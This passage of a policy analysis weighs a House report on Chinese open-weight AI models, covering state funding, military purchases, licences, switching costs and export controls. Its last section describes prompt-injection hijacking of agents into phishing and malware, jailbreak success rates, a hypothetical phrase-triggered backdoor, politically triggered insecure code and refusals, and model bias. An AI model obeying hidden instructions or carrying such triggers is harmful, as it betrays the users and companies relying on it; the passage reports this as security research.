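These writings are good evidence that influential people in China see a political benefit in foreign adoption, but weaker evidence of what the government has decided. Liu was making proposals, and thought China's open-source community still trailed America's.

### State money and company losses

The chairmen say that leading developers are "sustaining heavy losses" with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu and MiniMax published their accounts when they prepared to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the losses were indeed large:

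| Company and period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2024 | 312 million yuan | 2.96 billion yuan |
| Zhipu, January to June 2025 | 191 million yuan | 2.36 billion yuan |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $31 million | $465 million |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $512 million |

Part of each loss comes from changes in the paper value of investors' shares. Excluding these changes and similar items, MiniMax lost $186 million in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu's loss is easier to explain, since it spent more than eight times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2025.

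American developers also lost money. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Zhipu lost about $410 million that year, more than nine times its revenue. Investors in both countries were betting on future income, so the losses alone don't show a political purpose.

In March 2025 alone, Zhipu raised about 1.8 billion yuan, or about 60 percent of its previous year's loss, from investment vehicles linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. This supports what the chairmen say about state capital. But Chinese cities compete for promising companies, much as American states compete for car factories, and a city official in Chengdu probably cares more about local jobs than about which AI models American companies use.

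Governments also subsidize computing. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that companies could use to rent computing power. Such support lowers the cost of AI development whether or not a company publishes its model weights. To link the subsidies to foreign dependence, the chairmen would need evidence that officials required companies to release models abroad in return for the money.

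State capital also played a smaller role in the models in the chairmen's case studies than in Zhipu's. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that Airbnb uses, is profitable and can pay for AI from its shopping and cloud businesses. Moonshot, whose Kimi is the base model for Composer 2, raised much of its early money from Alibaba and private investors.

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives the state a larger role. The Indian think tank lists several motives that reinforce one another, including state-led mobilisation of capital and a long-term effort to sell Chinese cloud services abroad. It expects Beijing to begin restricting releases around late 2028, once the models are widely adopted. Such restrictions would make the chairmen's account more plausible, although a government worried about dangerous models might also impose them.

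The chairmen also write that "the monetization phase has begun". Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue rose from $12 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in September 2026, helped by higher prices. But most technology companies try to charge more once they have customers. Little of the developers' foreign income seems to have come from companies that download weights. According to China Daily's *AI prowess redefining business niches*, overseas customers provided 11.6 percent of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025, which works out at about $3 million. MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of that year, but most of its sales came from consumer apps for talking to invented characters and making videos.

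### What the military bought

The chairmen's evidence on the Chinese military comes mostly from purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises:

- In October 2024, a notice called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network.
- In January 2026, the military sought servers that could run Qwen and DeepSeek for a command information system.
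- In May, it asked for comments on a project that would run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents.
- On 2 July, it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions.
- On 10 July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

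The committees cite no real operation in which Chinese forces used DeepSeek. The July notice still matters because it describes training for attacks as well as defence.

None of these notices shows that a developer worked with the military. Anyone, including a Chinese military contractor, can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't stop them. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and nobody concluded that Meta was working for China. The project on the isolated network is especially weak evidence of cooperation, because its models would have to run without contacting their developers.

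The October 2024 notice could be more significant than the others. Zhipu's product director has said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, so the military would have needed Zhipu to supply it in order to run it on its own network. The military would not have needed Zhipu's help to get the smaller GLM models that the company had already published. The IANS account does not specify which GLM model the notice required.

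In the annex on Zhipu, the chairmen report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the military's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understand that the bureau's work includes intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. American intelligence agencies use that term for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the evidence for high confidence.

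The visitors could have been buying software, asking for technical help or giving Zhipu work. The chairmen do not say what the visitors discussed. Repeated visits by a cyber espionage unit are a good reason for an American company to be careful about Zhipu's own online services. The Commerce Department had already cited Zhipu's contribution to China's military modernisation when it put the company on its Entity List. Zhipu said that decision had no factual basis.

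This evidence suggests that Beijing has a reason to like open weights because its own agencies can use them, but it has little to do with foreign dependence. Cheung and Wang argue that China's government, banks and military must have the weights to run models offline on secret data, with no supplier able to cut them off. On that view, the policy is meant to enable uses like the isolated network in the May project.

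### Why companies publish their weights

Many American companies would not trust an unfamiliar company in Beijing with their data, whatever the price. Li Zixuan, the Zhipu product director, said of the American market that "people just don't accept your API". Publishing the weights lets those companies run the model themselves. Li said that Zhipu's leaders changed their minds about closed models after DeepSeek became famous by releasing R1, and that they hoped to earn money from services once more people knew Zhipu. He compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a bite, in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote.

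The shortage of chips is another reason Chinese developers release open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five percent of America's computing power. A developer with few chips cannot serve millions of foreign customers, but if it publishes its weights, American hosts will serve those customers on American machines. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open* (2026) concludes that open release was "not the result of some grand strategy" and grew out of companies' efforts to cope with limited hardware. But the hosts also get most of the money, as MERICS points out. Chan, an analyst interviewed by Scientific American, thinks the shortage makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

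Open release also helps with hiring. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that engineers are proud when others build on their work, and that openness makes a company more attractive to them. Developers the company doesn't employ also find faults and write useful tools.

Finally, the developers are competing with each other. In May 2024, DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war in which Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent and Baidu made two models free. The companies aimed these cuts mainly at Chinese customers. If rivals charge almost nothing, a developer gives up little income by publishing its weights, and it may win attention. Fortune (2026) adds that companies look for customers abroad because there is less profit to be made in China than in America.

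The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of open-weight models. When weights are public, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei can adapt their hardware to popular models, which weakens Nvidia's advantage. Wu noted that several chipmakers had quickly done so for DeepSeek. Makers of alternative chips could not do this with a closed American model.

### Which evidence separates the explanations

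Low prices and free weights fit all of these explanations, so they are little help in choosing between them. The table compares the chairmen's account with the commercial one.

| Evidence | If Beijing directs releases to create dependence | If companies release models to win users |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights and low prices | Expected | Expected |
| Higher prices after users arrive | Expected | Expected |
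| State investment in developers | Expected | Also likely, since cities and ministries support many industries |
| Major releases before a detailed state plan | Surprising | Expected |
| Large companies keeping some of their best models closed | Surprising if they do it from the start | Expected |
| State spending on AI centres abroad | Expected | Less likely |

The timing favours the commercial account. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, two years before the "AI+" plan. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and that companies had chosen open release to catch up quickly and gain market share. This slightly understates the government's earlier interest, because the State Council had already made openness a principle of its national AI plan in 2017.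 But that principle was general, and Long and colleagues were still asking for a specific plan after R1 came out.

Companies have also made different choices about whether to publish their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, although it has published some specialised ones, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Baidu preferred closed models for years before it changed course. Alibaba published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. Chinese media reported that its engineers wanted to release everything while its managers wanted more revenue from the API. They would have had less to disagree about if Beijing had ordered the company to spread its models abroad.

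Beijing could still have stopped the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Because it did not, Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that officials did not consider the releases an unacceptable risk. Officials have also discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The current openness is therefore a choice by the government as well as by the companies. "Deliberate" fairly describes a policy of permission and encouragement, but the word is misleading if readers take it to mean that the government designed the releases.

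### Dependence outside America

The chairmen's account is more convincing in developing countries, where Chinese companies sell much more than models. DFRLab (2026), a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, describes how a country that adopts one layer of Chinese technology has a reason to adopt the next, because the parts work well together. Each addition makes it more expensive to switch away from Chinese technology. Chinese state policy banks help to finance the deals.

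Colville found examples in Southeast Asia. The government of Guangxi, a Chinese region bordering Vietnam, put 10 billion yuan into an AI cooperation centre near Kuala Lumpur in 2025. Alibaba offered free training and free use of Qwen to academics in Indonesia. Alteredverse, a start-up in Singapore, tests products based on Qwen on its own servers but expects to move them to Alibaba's cloud at launch. The free model would then bring Alibaba a paying customer, as Amazon hopes Ergo will do in America.

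The results have been uneven. Malaysia is trying to work with both Chinese and American suppliers, but its 2026 budget named Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as partners and no Chinese company. A representative of a large Chinese technology group told Colville that its efforts to sell AI in Indonesia were as useless as putting ice in a hotpot.

Dependence could also develop without anyone planning it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CEPA's *Why China's Open-Source Message Wins* makes a similar point about countries that download a free model and end up relying on Chinese chips, cloud services and updates. If they are right, American officials would need to show that the dependence exists before they act, but not that Beijing wants it. Airbnb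 seems to have bought none of the related Chinese technology that CEPA describes.

The chairmen could have made that more modest argument. Beijing's motives help predict what it would do with any leverage, but the case for tracking Chinese models in power stations or banks does not depend on them.

### China's case and Montgomery's defence

Chinese officials and state media were presenting open models as a public benefit before the House report came out. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a July article by the state news agency Xinhua on Guangming Online, contrasts them with a Western approach that lets a few companies and countries monopolise AI. China promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and 29 countries agreed to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In China Daily's *China's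 open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), Evan Freidin argues that developers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia can adapt the models to their own languages without high costs.

Much of this is true. A developer in Jakarta can download Qwen and keep it, a useful option that OpenAI does not offer for its best models. But China can gain influence even as users gain access, as Zhang's article on carrying rules shows. State media also exaggerate the models' success. Xinhua reported that Malaysia had announced its national AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. According to Colville, Malaysia's trade ministry said two days after the announcement that the government had not approved or reviewed the project.

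Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defended the chairmen's reading in an interview with Smalley. He argued that because China is weaker in the most advanced models, its leaders are trying to make the world more dependent on its open ones, using the "traditional Chinese model of state policy and capital" to eliminate competition. He said that China knows this approach well, and that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money at the start.

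Huawei's history gives this argument some support. The company won customers abroad with low prices and help from Chinese state banks, and American carriers later needed public money to remove its equipment. Montgomery is also right that a company trying to save money may not consider risks to the whole country. Free Chinese models probably make it harder for American developers to profit from open models.

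But driving out competitors is profitable only if the winner can raise prices afterwards. Alibaba cannot charge for copies of Qwen that people already have, and any host can undercut it on those versions. If it charged a lot for new versions, customers could stay with the old ones or switch to a model like Ergo. By contrast, Huawei's customers had bought towers full of equipment that needed Huawei's parts and engineers. Chinese AI developers reach most of their foreign users through Hugging Face, an American company, so Washington has some leverage over them too.

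## How hard it would be to stop using a Chinese model

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen warn that a model that is cheap to adopt can become "costly to depend on and harder still to replace". Most of the uses DoorDash described to the committees look easy to move to another model. Switching is harder when a company has trained a model heavily or built other systems around it, and most of that difficulty comes from the company's own work.

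### What a developer can take back

A Chinese developer can stop publishing new versions, close its online service, end technical support or attach stricter terms to its next release, but it cannot delete copies of a model already stored on US servers.

In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run short of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A week later it published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without a subscription.

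American hosts can cut customers off too. Databricks, which offers Kimi models to its business customers, can suspend access immediately if it reasonably suspects that a customer has broken its terms. The customer could then run the same public weights on another host, provided it had kept its own copy of any fine-tuning.

Customers of a closed model can't keep running it if their access is cut off. One Friday evening in June, a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), from the Shenzhen trade office 深圳市商务发展促进中心. An American company might reasonably trust Washington more than Beijing, but neither government could have switched off a model the company already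 had a copy of.

A developer's legal power over downloaded weights is less certain. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models, grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights. The Kimi K3 licence contains neither word, but it also has no clause letting Moonshot end the permission. Moonshot could argue in an American court that it may withdraw a free licence, but that would be a slow and uncertain way to exert pressure, and the model would keep working in the meantime.

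### How a company can still become dependent

Suppose the furniture retailer keeps its 2026 copy of Qwen and Alibaba never releases another version. In 2029 the model will still write apologies for late sofas as well as it did in 2026. The retailer can put its current delivery rules in the model's instructions, so the model's outdated knowledge may not matter much.

A programming team would notice the model's age much sooner. Programmers adopt new software libraries released after the model was trained, and rival companies get tools that finish longer tasks. If researchers find a new way to trick the model, the developer may fix the problem only in a later version. Specialist hosts also tend to retire models that few customers use, and the company would then have to rent and manage its own machines.

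Companies therefore depend more on the developer's next model than on the model file they already have. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3.1 Pro in November 2026, with at least three versions in between. A company that upgrades each time builds up instructions, training scripts and staff experience that suit Kimi. Moving to a new version of Kimi usually takes less work than moving to Ergo or Mistral, so the company may stay with Moonshot even when a rival's model is slightly better.

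### The work of replacing a model

The retailer would first have to choose a substitute that can run on its machines, handles its customers' languages and has an acceptable licence. Published rankings can narrow the list, but they are a poor guide to how well a model handles emails about sofas, so the retailer would test several models on its own messages.

It would then repeat the fine-tuning. The changes it made to Qwen's weights are useless in a model with a different design, but the past replies it trained on are not. If it kept 5,000 of them, averaging 500 tokens, and trained on each three times, the new model would process 7.5 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 32 billion weights:

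6 × 32 billion × 7.5 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

One modern AI chip could do that much arithmetic in about an hour, although the retailer would need several chips to hold the model. Repeating light fine-tuning takes little computing if the company has kept its data.

Replacing Kimi in Composer 2 would be a much larger job for Anysphere. The company estimates that its further training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base did, and it would have to repeat much of that training on a new base. But training models is part of Anysphere's business, and it could change the base when it builds its next one.

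Rewriting the instructions is fiddly because engineers add sentences over time to correct one model's faults, such as apologising twice or inventing a delivery date. A new model may not have those faults and will have others that need correcting.

Testing can take longer than training. Suppose the old model makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of its replies, and the retailer wants to notice if the new one does so in 3 percent. If it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it needs about this many replies from each model:

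(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

At two minutes a reply, checking 7,600 replies would take one person more than six weeks. A bank deciding whether to block a payment would want to detect much smaller differences, so it would need many more examples.

Finally, the retailer would have to change the systems connected to the model. A refund program may require the answer in an exact format. It may also send a case to a human whenever the model's confidence score falls below 0.8, but a score of 0.8 from a new model may mean something different. Search tools can be harder to change because many use a small model to turn each document into a list of numbers. Lists from different models are not comparable, so a company that switches models has to process its whole archive again.

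### DoorDash's estimates

According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The chairmen write in the foreword that replacing models "can take months of work", which DoorDash's answer supports for the embedded model but contradicts for most other uses.

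Neither Bot Mutiny nor IANS identifies the embedded model or gives the number of people the work would need. Six months could mean a large team rebuilding an important system, or two engineers waiting for a quiet period to test a change. DoorDash also had a reason to sound flexible, since the chairmen had asked in July about its plans for replacing a model. The estimates are forecasts, and engineers often underestimate such jobs.

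DoorDash's published account of its code reviews makes the quick estimate believable, at least for that use. The company already divides the reviews between Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5, so its engineers could send Kimi's share elsewhere without designing a new system. It also has its own test for comparing combinations of models, DashBench, so it has already done much of the preparation for replacing any one of them. According to ComplexDiscovery, DoorDash reported that the current pair did better on DashBench than the Claude models it was then using, at lower cost.

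The six-month case allows a rough estimate of how much a supplier could exploit. Assume that the work would occupy five engineers who cost $200,000 a year each, including benefits:

5 × 0.5 years × $200,000 = $500,000

If DoorDash expected to use the replacement for two years, switching would cost it $250,000 a year. A supplier could charge up to about that much more than an equally good rival before DoorDash would save money by leaving. DoorDash could also keep its existing version, so a Chinese developer could charge only for the improvement in a new one.

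The press accounts give no similar estimate for Airbnb. Its assistant deals directly with guests and hosts, so Airbnb would probably need more testing than DoorDash would for code reviews, where an engineer can reject a bad suggestion.

### Newer licences and the "monetization phase"

The chairmen claim that "the monetization phase has begun" partly because, they say, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Kimi K3's licence does require this. Under the K2 licence, Moonshot AI asked large companies only to display the model's name. Willison (2026) noticed that the K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified version of the permissive MIT licence.

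The licence that Moonshot AI attached to K3 has two main conditions:

- A company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Such a business gives outsiders access to a model and meaningful control over what goes into it.
- A company must prominently display "Kimi K3" in any commercial product above the same user and revenue thresholds that applied to Kimi K2.5.

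Neither condition applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners", meaning approved hosts.

DoorDash could therefore use K3 for internal code reviews without paying or displaying anything. If Airbnb put K3 in its guest assistant on servers it managed itself, it would probably have to display K3's name. It probably wouldn't have to negotiate an agreement, because the licence's definition of "Model as a Service" excludes ordinary products with a built-in model. Amazon would need an agreement even to put K3 in a shopping assistant, because it sells access to models through Bedrock.

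Moonshot is mainly charging the hosts. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Hosts will presumably pass some of the cost on, so American companies could help fund Moonshot without having a contract with it. Companies that use K3 through an approved host also don't have to tell their customers, which avoids the argument that Anysphere had over Composer 2.

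Other developers have tightened their terms in different ways. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes Zhipu's August licence as close to MIT except for one clause above $10 billion. If that figure refers to annual revenue, the clause would cover Airbnb and DoorDash, which each took in more than $10 billion in 2024. MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of M2.7, and Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6-Plus only through its API, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*

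These changes support the chairmen's claim about newer models, but such terms are not new. When Alibaba released its first Qwen models in 2023, it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Meta had a similar rule for Llama, with a threshold of 700 million. Alibaba later dropped its threshold for many models and adopted Apache 2.0, which is some evidence against a steady plan to lure users in and then charge them.

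The new terms also do not apply to older releases, because each licence covers only the model it comes with. DoorDash's copy of Kimi K2.6 is therefore not subject to the K3 conditions.

### Limits on exports from China

The Chinese government could also restrict the supply of new models. *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* (The Next Web), citing Reuters, reports that the commerce ministry led talks this year with Chinese developers about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered closed and open models, and participants also discussed penalties for leaking or stealing the technology, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). The chairmen say Beijing has "reportedly considered" such limits.

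By the time they published, China had proposed a more detailed and apparently milder plan. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The plan would therefore not affect the Qwen models Airbnb already runs.

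ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post on how the rules would treat new models, from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The list sets three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. China would ban exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data". Open-source releases would get automatic licences, and the account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed their registration.

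Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and APIs. This would suit a government that wanted leverage, because it could cut off a service later but could not recall a downloaded file. Automatic licences for open releases suggest that leverage is not the aim. But once companies have to register, officials could tighten the procedure without writing a new system of controls.

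The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a possible policy of "selective openness", in which China keeps good-enough models open and restricts the most advanced ones. This would hardly affect the retailer, but it might affect Anysphere, which needs a base model strong enough to compete with Claude and GPT. Anysphere would then have to consider the American alternatives more seriously.

### The comparison with Huawei, ZTE and DJI

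The chairmen begin their foreword with three Chinese hardware companies. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress created a programme to remove the equipment in March 2020 and gave it $1.9 billion that December. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved costs of about $4.98 billion. Congress did not cover the shortfall until December 2024, 12 years after the warning, when it let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion and repay it from an auction of radio spectrum.

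DJI's cheap drones became common among police departments, farmers, builders and companies that inspect power lines. In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made drone models and components. Owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could still sell models the FCC had already approved.

| | Huawei and ZTE equipment | DJI drones | Downloaded Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
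| Price | Low | Low | Free, apart from computing |
| US response | Removal funding eight years after the 2012 warning | Limits on new models after wide adoption | House report three years after the first Qwen release |
| Need for the maker | Parts, updates and engineers | Parts, batteries and updates | None, unless the user wants a newer version |
| Replacement | Crews change equipment on towers | Owners buy new aircraft | Engineers install, train and test another model |
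| Finding it | Visible equipment with a maker's label | Visible aircraft with a maker's label | Renamed copies, sometimes inside other products |

The chairmen are right that models can be harder to find than hardware, so the hardware comparison understates this part of the problem. A carrier can send someone up a tower to read the label on the equipment, but a hospital that buys scheduling software may have no way to learn that a supplier's supplier built it on Qwen.

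It overstates the maker's power. In August 2026 China tightened export controls on drone-related goods bound for the United States, in retaliation for American measures, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a briefing from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation. Those controls could affect an American drone owner who needs a Chinese motor, but no equivalent order could stop Airbnb's copy of Qwen from answering guests.

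Smalley reports that the chairmen also predict that removing entrenched models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. If each replacement cost $500,000, the figure assumed for DoorDash's hardest case, $5 billion would pay for 10,000 of them. The American economy might one day contain that many deeply embedded Chinese models, but nobody has counted them. Taxpayers would not necessarily pay to replace them. Congress paid for the rural carriers because many could not afford new networks, whereas DoorDash can afford five engineers for six months. Small hospitals and water utilities would have a better case for help.

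Companies often replace an AI model within a year or two because a better one has come out, whereas carriers may keep a radio on a tower for ten years or more. If Washington responded slowly, restricting only new Chinese models in sensitive uses as it did with drones, many older ones would disappear through ordinary upgrades without anyone having to trace them. The remaining copies would mostly be in products that nobody maintains, where they would be hardest to find.

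## Hidden flaws and political bias in the models

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers in Ohio keeps its customers' messages away from China, but it still relies on weights that a Chinese developer trained. In the fifth finding of the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen warn that such models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning covers three different problems, which the furniture retailer might meet like this:

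- An accidental weakness: a customer hides the instruction "refund this order" in an email, and the model obeys it.
- Political bias: a customer in Taipei asks about delivery to Taiwan, and the model adds that Taiwan is part of China.
- A deliberate backdoor: the model works normally until an email contains a particular phrase, and then approves any refund, because someone trained it to.

Researchers have documented accidental weaknesses and political bias in several Chinese models. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released one.

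### Less secure code

According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The likely source is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1 by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and told the model whom the code was for, using 121 different descriptions. One was "a financial institution based in Tibet", and another gave no details at all. The descriptions had no bearing on the programming. Because a model's answers vary, CrowdStrike sent each combination five times:

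50 tasks × 121 descriptions × 5 repeats = 30,250 answers

A second language model then graded the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when CrowdStrike did not say what the code was for, and in 27.2 percent when CrowdStrike said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, which is relative to the 19 percent baseline. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

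The result is less certain than the total of 30,250 answers suggests. Each description produced only 250 answers, so if the baseline also came from 250, the comparison is between about 68 vulnerable answers and 48. A gap that large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred, and with 120 descriptions compared with the baseline, a few such gaps would be likely even if R1 had no bias. The finding is more convincing because CrowdStrike found significant increases for the topics one would expect: Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike also checked 85 of the grades by hand and found the grading model 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code. It does not say whether it hid the political details from that model, which might have its own bias.

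In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked but had no real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while R1's websites for a football fan club had much milder ones.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

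CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things. That association could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm it.

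For a company like DoorDash, the 19 percent baseline matters more than the increase, because its engineers rarely have reason to mention Falun Gong. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a baseline of 16 percent for a Western open model, so a company should check the code from either model before using it.

### A partial replication on newer models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) comes closest to replicating CrowdStrike's study. In May 2026 Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It focused on whether the user seemed to work for the US government, while CrowdStrike had focused on a different detail.

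When the prompt mentioned a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose 130 percent. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose 5 to 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell 18 percent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 also had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so the result most relevant to the chairmen's coding case is reassuring.

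The study has several weaknesses. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model. It published no margins of error for the changes, and a 5 percent rise could easily be noise. Its chart compares only a neutral prompt with the American one, although Booz Allen also tested prompts that named a Chinese government agency. If Qwen's code got just as bad for the Chinese agency, the cause would have nothing to do with the United States. Qwen might, for example, write longer and more complicated programs for any government.

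Booz Allen is also inconsistent about refusals. It says the Chinese models refused every task directed against China and accepted the matching task against Russia, but no model in its chart has an average refusal rate above 80 percent.

Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and it promotes its own expertise in testing them. But it acknowledges that the models wrote no backdoors into their code and that it has no proof of intentional flaws. It says topics such as Taiwanese independence led to refusals or "noticeably more vulnerable code", but gives no figures for the code. No published study therefore seems to have fully replicated CrowdStrike's exact finding on current models yet.

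### Hijacked agents

The chairmen also draw on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Part of the test concerned agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used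 a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Those figures are for models now more than a year old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a newer Zhipu model. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' extra filters switched on, which may explain part of the gap. A company that runs GLM-5.2 itself could add its own filters.

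GLM-5.2's results suggest that DeepSeek's poor performance was a fixable fault rather than a feature of all Chinese models. American models are also vulnerable to hijacking, though to a lesser degree. In a public competition that CAISI analysed with British and private partners, more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models.

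### Political answers

In September 2025, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. It next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on an expanded set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. CAISI reported in December 2025 that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English.

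The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China overlooked this difference when they wrote to Anysphere in April 2026. They supported the charge of political bias with CAISI's results for DeepSeek, but Anysphere had used a Kimi model. CAISI had already described an earlier Kimi model as "relatively uncensored" in English, which most of Cursor's American customers presumably work in.

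CAISI does not seem to have published any newer figures on political bias. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, but the results it released in May covered only capability and cost. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 included no censorship test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking ability. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, asked the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study both.

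The best recent figures come from *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories and counted how often material about China replaced much or all of the answer. The table shows the results for the ten most sensitive topics.

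| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
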